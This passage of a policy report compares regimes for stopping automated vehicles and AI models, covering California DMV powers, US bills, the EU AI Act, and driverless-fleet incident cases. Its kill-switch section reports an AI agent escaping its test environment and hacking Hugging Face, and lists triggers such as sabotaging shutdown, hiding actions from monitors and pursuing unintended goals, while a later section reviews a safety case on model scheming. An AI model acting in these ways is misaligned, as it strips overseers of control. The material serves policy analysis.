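To get a restriction lifted, the maker applies to the DMV with data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies that led to the restriction. Suppose the imagined taxis ran in California on a driving system with the same problem with reflective sheets. After the first injury, the DMV could ban them from streets with roadworks but let them carry passengers elsewhere. The company might then retrain its network, test it on several thousand new images of workers with shiny loads and submit the results. The DMV would have to judge whether the fix works and whether retraining has worsened the network's performance in other scenes.

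Narrow restrictions cost a company less than suspension, so officials can reasonably impose them earlier and with less proof. But a department under pressure from a large employer might use them as an excuse, shortening the fleet's operating hours when it ought to stop the fleet. The department can still suspend or revoke a permit, including where cars pose an "imminent hazard", and it doesn't have to try a milder measure first.

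Local emergency officials can now declare an area closed to automated vehicles. Companies then have two minutes from receiving the message to direct their cars to leave. They must also answer calls from firefighters, police and ambulance crews within 30 seconds.

Police can also report a driverless car's traffic violations through a *notice of noncompliance*. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thinks the car put someone in danger. The start date for these notices is almost certainly 1 July 2026, which Covington gives, although the State Assembly gives 1 January. The July date is in AB 1777, the 2024 law that created the notices, and the DMV didn't adopt its procedure until 28 April.

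### What Californian companies must report

California used to require crash reports only from companies that were still testing. It now requires them from every permit holder, in the federal format, and will continue to even if NHTSA drops its order. Companies must also report total miles, which lets the DMV calculate rates. They must report every *immobilisation*, where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it, including how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Previously the DMV learned of these events from social media and the news.

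The new rules abolish disengagement reports, whose totals a company could lower by telling its test drivers to wait before taking over. Companies that are testing must instead report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Hard braking means slowing by 3 metres per second or more, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for half a second. They must also report each time a test driver takes over after a system failure.

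The change makes the figures harder to manipulate, but it may lose some useful warnings. Suppose a test car is heading for a worker with a reflective sheet and its driver brakes by hand. The system hasn't braked hard, because it detected nothing to brake for. This may not count as a failure either, since the new rules describe a failure as a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. The old rules would have required a report, because the driver took over for safety reasons. A short description of each such takeover would be worth collecting, even if nobody turned the total into a score.

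### The SELF DRIVE Act

A bill in Congress would limit what states such as California can do. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* describes the draft SELF DRIVE Act, which Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released in January 2026. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of an automated driving system at Level 3 or above. The safety case would explain how the system detects pedestrians, responds to school buses and emergency vehicles, recognises the edge of its operational design domain and comes to a safe stop. Makers would certify that they had completed the safety case but would not need anyone's approval before selling the car.

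Sidley doubts that this fits the rest of the law. American vehicle standards must be objective, but the draft uses words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", which a maker and a regulator could interpret differently in good faith. A maker could therefore challenge NHTSA's right to reject a safety case that the agency thought was weak.

Under the draft, no state could prohibit the sale or introduction of an automated vehicle whose maker had developed a safety case. The draft would also replace NHTSA's crash order with a national database, which state agencies could consult, but they could not demand the same crash reports themselves. Makers would have to supply their mileage each quarter for at least five years, an improvement on the present order. A separate draft would raise the number of vehicles an exemption can cover from 2,500 to 90,000 a year.

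Supporters of automated driving make two main arguments for national rules. Companies say automated cars could soon reduce road deaths, which reached an estimated 39,345 in the United States in 2024. They also complain that requirements differ by state, so a car that is legal in Arizona may need new permits and paperwork in California. ITS America (2025), a transport technology association, asked the federal government to find a consistent approach to required safety cases, with criteria and metrics for judging them.

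Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, told Congress in January that the draft required nothing for safety except the safety case, which he compared to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves" and never hand in. States would lose their powers even though no federal rule had replaced them, and the public would have to rely on NHTSA's slow defect investigations. Passengers might not be able to sue, because the draft would let companies require private arbitration in their contracts. Brooks also objected that the bill leaves out Level 2 cars, which he said had been involved in more deaths and injuries over the past decade than cars at all higher levels combined.

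Brooks and Sidley read the limits on state law differently. Brooks thought the limits could cover state rules on insurance, registration, crash investigation and even traffic. Sidley noted that the wording concerns manufacture and sale, so a state might still be able to revoke a licence for cars already on its roads. If Sidley is right, California would lose much of its say over whether cars could be used in the first place, but would keep its power to stop a fleet afterwards. Courts would have to settle the disagreement, possibly while the cars were in use.

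The argument for national consistency is good, but it supports a national review of safety cases at least as well as it supports self-certification. A single federal assessment of each system would spare companies duplicate work and still have someone other than the maker examine the evidence. NHTSA would need many more engineers to do this, which may be why neither party has proposed it.

Latta introduced the bill on 5 February 2026, after versions in 2017 and 2021 had failed. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, report that as of June the responsible House committee had no bipartisan consensus on it and had approved a wider vehicle-safety bill without major provisions on automated cars. The committee's leaders still hoped to add Latta's bill to a large transportation bill.

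That transportation bill, which another committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May, has its own section on automated trucks. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as ones with human drivers, so the bill does contain an acceptance criterion. In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

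### Britain, the United Nations and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, unlike American federal law, requires the transport minister to authorise a self-driving vehicle before it is used. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives.

The minister, much like the DMV now, can impose milder sanctions than suspension, including fines, orders to correct a problem and orders to put things right for people the car has harmed. Companies commit a crime if they mislead the government about safety or withhold relevant information, so a British safety case has more legal force than one that an American maker keeps to itself. The minister also appoints the Act's incident inspectors, which makes them less independent of the approving authority than the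 NTSB is of NHTSA.

Most of this has not yet taken effect, and full implementation is due in the second half of 2027. The government had planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the Act.

Many other countries rely on *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before sale and its decision is accepted by countries that apply the same UN regulation. A UN regulation from 2021 lets authorities approve Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h. The new draft on automated driving is much broader. Under it, an authority would audit how the maker manages safety, examine its safety case and check the system's performance on a track and on real roads. The maker would then have to monitor its cars and report problems.

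A UN working party backed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that adopts vehicle regulations, for a vote in June. Such regulations take legal effect at least six months after adoption, so no car could hold an approval under this one before about the start of 2027. The United States and China don't belong to the agreement on type approval, so the working party drafted a parallel text for countries outside it. That text can be used with self-certification, but a country that votes for it doesn't have to adopt it. Type approval covers only the vehicle, and each country's traffic law still determines whether a car may drive without a person in charge.

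China requires government approval for ordinary car models and has been cautious about extending it to automated ones. In 2023 four ministries announced a pilot scheme for Levels 3 and 4, and in 2024 they chose nine groups of carmakers and operators to take part. In December 2025 the industry ministry conditionally approved the first two Level 3 models. One, from Changan, could drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. The other, from BAIC's Arcfox brand, could do so on certain fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Designated operators ran the cars, so private buyers could not yet use the feature. City governments issue separate permits for driverless taxis.

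China also controls software changes after a car is sold. Since February 2025 makers have had to file updates with the authorities before sending them to cars, and updates that affect automated driving need approval. For a company that retrains its network every month, this would be far more restrictive than the American system, which lets it send out each new version immediately. In September 2025 China's industry ministry also published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply to new models from 2027. The United States has no federal performance standard for these systems beyond rules for particular features such as automatic emergency braking.

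The table sets out who holds the main powers in each place.

| Place | Who approves before use | Against what | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nobody; the maker certifies | Equipment standards, with none for automated driving as a whole | NHTSA can order a recall, but the maker usually acts first |
| United States, under the draft SELF DRIVE Act | Nobody; the maker certifies its own safety case | A list of competencies that the case must explain | NHTSA as now; states perhaps only once cars are in use |
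| California | The DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for taxi services | Test miles, a safety case and no "unreasonable risk" | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes; emergency officials clear an area |
| Britain, when fully in force | The transport minister | A self-driving test, with careful and competent drivers as the benchmark | The minister suspends or withdraws authorisation; police seize single vehicles |
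| Countries applying the draft UN regulation | A national type-approval authority | No unreasonable risk, and at least the safety of a competent and careful driver | The authority withdraws approval; national traffic law can bar use |
| China | The industry ministry for car models; cities for driverless taxis | Conditions for each model, including place and top speed | The ministry suspends a pilot; the market regulator orders a recall; cities withdraw taxi permits |

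## General AI law: the EU AI Act and proposed shutdown powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI in nearly every industry, whereas the rules for aircraft, medical devices and cars each cover one. It sets requirements that a system must meet before sale and provides powers to act against it afterwards, but most of the requirements don't apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

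### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems. According to *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of this part of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The imagined collapsed-lung software would meet both conditions, because EU law requires outside assessment of most diagnostic software.

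A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Many of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, concern people's rights. The list also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

A safety component is a component meant to prevent harm, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The 2026 amendments exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that sends a lift to the busiest floor is used for convenience, but it counts as a safety component if a failure could open the doors onto an empty shaft.

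| Use | Who assesses it before use | When the Act's main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, lifts and some other products | Usually an outside body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in road traffic and utilities | The company that supplies the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Aircraft, cars and machinery | Whoever the industry's own law names | When that law adopts the requirements |

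Little of the Act applies directly to aircraft and cars. EU bodies must instead work its requirements into each industry's rules, as EASA is doing for aviation. The 2026 amendments extended this approach to machinery, so a factory robot now falls mainly under machinery law.

### Who assesses the system

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the outside body that already examines a medical device also checks it against the AI requirements. Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they have followed official standards. A maker keeps that option only if it has also followed standards covering all the AI requirements.

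A company that supplies safety components for traffic or utilities, such as software that controls the pressure in a gas network, assesses them itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III, assessment by an outside body can be compulsory only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but must consider whether enough qualified assessors exist.

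The requirements cover areas such as training data, accuracy and human oversight, but set no maximum failure rate. A company must reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, so in a self-assessment it both chooses and applies the acceptance criterion. European standards bodies are supposed to supply more detail, and a system that follows their published standards is presumed to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the postponement gives these bodies time to finish.

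A system needs a new assessment if a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment affects its compliance or alters its purpose. Changes to a learning system that the company specified in advance don't require a new assessment. This resembles the FDA's pre-agreed change plans, but under self-assessment no regulator has to approve the list of changes.

The postponement also gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems before the new duties begin. The Act will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, although suppliers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could release a medical device in July 2028 and avoid the duties for years. How much retraining counts as a significant change will therefore matter a great deal.

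### Monitoring, reports and recalls

Once a high-risk system is on sale, its supplier must follow a written plan for collecting data on how it performs throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

The supplier must also report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines:

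| What happened | Latest time for a report after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The company must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. It can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

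The company must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. Otherwise, it could retrain a network and leave nobody able to reproduce the failure.

Near misses are not serious incidents under the EU AI Act, because the definition requires actual harm. EU medical-device law has a wider definition that covers near misses, including events that might have led to death or serious injury. Makers of medical AI report safety incidents under that law and use the AI Act's procedure only for breaches of fundamental rights.

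An authority with good reason to think a system dangerous must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. The authority can demand the training and test data, and can see the source code if other evidence proves inadequate. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, which can mean disabling software that customers already use. The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the company at most 15 working days to carry out the order.

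If the company doesn't act, the authority can ban or recall the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban or recall counts as justified, and the other authorities must take suitable measures too. If someone objects, the Commission must decide whether it is justified within six months of the authority's original notice.

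National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the authorities probably can't do much with these particular powers before then.

### A compliant system that is still dangerous

Suppose a city buys traffic lights that use a camera and a neural network to keep cars waiting while anyone is on the crossing. The supplier trains the network on recordings from that city, tests it thoroughly and follows every relevant standard. A clinic then opens beside one of the crossings. The network turns out to miss 1 in 200 people in low wheelchairs, a group too small to have affected its average test score.

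The authority might first look for a breach, and could order a correction if it showed that the test data should have included more wheelchair users. But the supplier may have done everything that the Act and the standards required, a case covered by the European Commission's *Article 82*. If an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies but still presents a risk to health or safety, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, even if only one city has reported a problem.

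The Act's idea of a dangerous system comes from general product law, under which a product is dangerous if its possible harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. American vehicle regulators look for a similar "unreasonable risk." This test lets an authority consider dangers that the standards don't cover, but a company can't calculate in advance whether its system will pass.

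If compliance protected a system from further orders, the lights could keep endangering wheelchair users until a committee rewrote the standard. The Boeing 737 MAX had also passed its approval process, and authorities were right to ground it. Still, a supplier that followed the rules could fairly complain about having to pay for changes. As a safeguard for suppliers, Article 82 requires the authority to report its findings to the Commission, which reviews the national measures and decides whether they are justified. The article sets no fixed deadline for the Commission, so a supplier might wait a long time for an answer.

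The power will cover fewer systems than its wording suggests. It doesn't apply to medical devices and similar products if their own laws already have an equivalent procedure, and it excludes aircraft and cars entirely. It will matter most for traffic systems and utilities, where suppliers assess their own systems. The examination that leads to an Article 82 order may then be the first by anyone outside the supplier.

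### Stopping general-purpose models

An authority can judge whether the traffic lights are safe enough because everyone knows what they are for. It is much harder to agree on what would make a general-purpose AI model safe enough, because the same model might write software and answer medical questions.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model when "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as a power to require these measures. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions.

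The United States has no comparable law. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days later, on 23 July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives.

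The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava points out that the bill also applies to companies that build products on other firms' models, though few earn enough to qualify.

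Covered companies would have to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to find that at least one of these had happened:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
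- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The government could therefore act before anyone is hurt, for example when a system hides its actions from a monitor. But the description of an unintended goal is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a coding assistant that cheats on a programming task. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which limits what the Secretary could do about a trivial case.

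The company would have to confirm as soon as practicable that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request wouldn't pause the order, and it would count as refused if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

The bill may not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to companies that make the technology available to others, and it excludes events during structured tests. The OpenAI agent was being tested, though lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion still applies once an agent has broken out of a test.

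In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Like the vehicle bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

The federal government may already have stopped two models by other means. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. This press release comes from politicians who want a new power, so it is weak evidence of why the department acted or whether it was right to. If their account is accurate, officials used a law designed for controlling exports to decide whether a product was too dangerous to use.

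### An outside review of a developer's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It said that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

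*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what happened when six outsiders each spent about a day a week on this document for three months. They praised its clear structure and thoughtful tests, but found several things missing:

- DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included any single incident that killed 100 to 1,000 people or cost more than $1 billion.
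- The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- It didn't specify which tools and safeguards were part of the system, or what new behaviour would make the case invalid.
- The published material contained no full analysis of the hazards or of how rigorous the evidence needed to be.

The reviewers also challenged the argument itself. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. A model with similar access might cause severe harm through one bad change that its supervisors accepted. DeepMind had claimed that ordinary oversight stops humans from doing such damage, but the reviewers found that only a loose analogy supported this claim.

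The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing analysis may exist in private. They also couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case when it released the model. But an official deciding whether to stop the model would lack the same information, and nobody can work out whether the risk is acceptable without a definition of severe harm or a description of where the model runs.

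### Whether government should hold the switch

The main reason to let someone outside the company order a shutdown is that the company loses money while its model is switched off, and many of the people at risk are not its customers. Officials may also know about threats that the company doesn't. A law with an appeal process is also better than adapting an export rule in a hurry. Supporters of the bill add that customers will trust AI more if they know somebody can stop it.

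Officials might lack the expertise to use the power well. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors with access to confidential information examine the leading AI companies, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill. Of their four levels of assurance, they consider the top two, at which auditors take much less on trust, not yet feasible. Even a well-informed official might therefore have to rely heavily on the company's own account.

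Shutting down a model that hospitals and power companies depend on may be more dangerous than leaving it running with some functions disabled. The bill tells officials to consider this when they write the detailed rules. Bhargava expects companies to object to the cost of building in the controls, since some existing systems lack them. DW points out that a shutdown would still depend on the company's cooperation. An order to the company also wouldn't shut down copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

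A government could also abuse the power, because a broad definition of an incident makes it easier to punish a company that officials dislike. Court review helps, but the company would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended the order.

The lack of an acceptance criterion is a stronger objection to licensing these models than to stopping them in an emergency. An official doesn't need to know exactly how safe a model should be to see that it has broken into another company's computers. Deciding when to allow the model back into use is harder. The bill doesn't limit how long an order lasts or specify what evidence would end it, whereas California's vehicle regulator can lift a restriction once a company shows that it has fixed the problem. Congress could improve the bill by making each order expire after a few weeks unless officials renew it and publish their reasons, and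 by requiring them to specify what the company must show to restart the model.

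## Case reports: driverless fleets stopped after incidents

State officials in the United States have stopped self-driving cars several times, and each time someone had to decide what would justify letting them back on the road. The cases of Uber in 2018, Pony.ai in 2021, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026 range from a death to events in which nobody was hurt.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. One of Uber's self-driving test cars, a modified Volvo, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed, but she was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact.

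The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The NTSB reconstructed the timeline from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Kept its speed, about 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, changing several times | Kept its speed |
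| 2.6 | A bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Dropped the steering plan and delayed any braking |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

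Uber had added the one-second delay because the system raised many false alarms and engineers didn't want the car to brake hard for each one. They relied on the employee to act during the delay. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the delay began, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 17 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes. Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber switched it off whenever its system was driving, to keep the two from interfering.

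Uber suspended its tests in every city the next day. Arizona didn't require a permit for a test car with an employee at the wheel, so officials had no permit to withdraw. Governor Doug Ducey had earlier courted self-driving companies by promising light regulation, but on 26 March, eight days after the crash, he ordered the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing.

Uber and the governor both acted before the cause was known. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB gave the employee's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of the people at the wheel, as well as Arizona's oversight. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

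Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, after Pennsylvania's transport department agreed. It put two employees in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and drove only by day and at low speeds. These precautions were sensible, but Uber had proposed them itself, and no authority had published a standard that Uber had to meet before returning.

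### Pony.ai in Fremont, 2021

On 28 October 2021, Pony.ai was testing a car without a driver in Fremont, California, when the car's driving system shut down. Within 2.5 seconds, the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, but nobody was hurt.

The California State Assembly traces the shutdown to small rounding errors. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ by a trivial amount. One of Pony.ai's diagnostic checks could be triggered by such a difference, as if the car had lost its position. This safety check therefore turned off a system that was working. An employee at the wheel might have taken over in time, but the car was operating without one.

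The DMV suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing on 19 November, 22 days after the crash. The State Assembly's paper calls this a revocation, but the department called it a suspension at the time. A company can have a suspension lifted by correcting the problem, but after a revocation it has to apply again.

NHTSA accepted the corrected code, but in May 2022 the DMV revoked Pony.ai's other permit, for testing with a safety driver, because some of the drivers had poor driving records. The DMV allowed testing with a driver again that December. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California and now runs its cars in China.

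### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

San Francisco officials had warned about driverless cars for months before the state acted. In January 2023 the county transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars blocking traffic, in some cases for hours. In August the commission nevertheless allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), to run its taxi service around the clock.

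Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car began to pull out of traffic, as it was programmed to do, and dragged the woman 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

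Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

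Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise staff at the meeting knew about the dragging, but nobody from the company told the officials.

The State Assembly's paper calls the DMV's action both a revocation and a suspension. The DMV's announcement called it a suspension and set no end date. To return, Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had dealt with the problems. Two days after the announcement, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. It then recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one.

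Cruise never got its driverless permits back. GM stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason the service ended.

### Waymo on the freeways, 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, started offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. It reported the first problems in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form that makers use to notify the agency of a recall. In six separate events in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures.

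On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo found that its system had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A Bay Area couple told CBS News that their car had sped through a construction zone with police following it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

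Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. By 29 June it had updated every car that could drive without a person. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo told NHTSA that freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), it resumed in late July, which may be when passengers could ride on freeways again.

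Waymo appears to have decided by itself to return. The DMV later mentioned "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents, but the recall report attributes the restrictions to a committee inside Waymo. The State Assembly's paper, dated 8 June, lists only two actions that the DMV had ever taken against self-driving companies, neither of them against Waymo.

The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo's next recall report listed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the last three, cars drove into lanes marked off with cones, three days after Waymo had updated the software again to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

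On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. It used its new power to restrict a permit, so the taxis could continue on ordinary streets.

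Accounts of the Burlingame incident give different dates. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* puts it on 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which fits Waymo's report of three cars on 9 November. If the later date is right, the DMV acted within two days, just after the newest fix had failed. The earlier date would mean that the DMV took six days, and that three cars may have entered closed lanes on two occasions in one week.

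The order became public only on 17 November. By then Waymo had also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though it continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer directing traffic was briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already fixed the junction problem, but on 30 November its only remedy for closed lanes was still to keep the cars off freeways.

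The DMV called the episodes recurring, which is more accurate than Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents". Waymo's two recall reports list at least 24 incidents in Arizona and California, and more followed each of three attempted fixes. The April fix may have worked for closed ramps, since the cars in the May incidents made a different mistake. The incidents could still be rare per mile, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly.

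Waymo also stressed that the November incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but this is weak evidence that they were harmless. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, eleven incidents without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of nearly one in four such incidents. A car moving at freeway speed could easily kill a road worker. Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but, as with the imagined fleet, that average may not hold for road workers.

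To return, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The department hasn't published a pass mark or a timetable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars met 5,000 closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November and wrongly entered 11 of them, or about 1 in 450. About 1,400 closures without a mistake would then be good evidence that new software was better than the old. Showing that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such closures, or eight months of driving at the same rate. A small test fleet with specialists at the wheel would need much longer, so Waymo's return could take weeks or years, depending on the target the DMV chooses.

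### What moved the authorities

The table compares the four stops.

| | Uber | Pony.ai | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | A death | A damaged sign and car | A serious injury | None in the closed-lane incidents of November |
| What the system did | Kept reclassifying a pedestrian, then delayed braking | Shut itself down over a rounding error | Moved off with a person underneath | Drove into closed freeway lanes |
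| Who stopped it | Uber, then the governor | The DMV | The DMV, then Cruise in other states | The DMV, then Waymo in other states |
| Official power | An order to the state's transport department | Suspension of the driverless testing permit | Suspension of both driverless permits | A ban on freeways, added to both driverless permits |
| Time from incident to official stop | 8 days | 22 days | 22 days | 2 or 6 days |
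| What return required | No published terms | Correcting the problem to the DMV's satisfaction | Correcting the problems to the DMV's satisfaction | Evidence of safe driving around construction zones and emergency vehicles |
| Result | Left Arizona, tested elsewhere nine months later | Tested with drivers again after 13 months | Never regained its driverless permits | Still off freeways on 30 November 2026 |

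Harm only partly explains when the DMV acts. It suspended Pony.ai's permit after a crash that injured no one and damaged a sign, and it restricted Waymo before any road worker had been hurt. Harm doesn't always lead to a stop either. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, but the DMV had taken no action against Waymo by June, judging by the State Assembly's paper. A single collision may not be the car's fault, but a car that drives into a closed lane or switches itself off has plainly malfunctioned, even if no one is nearby.

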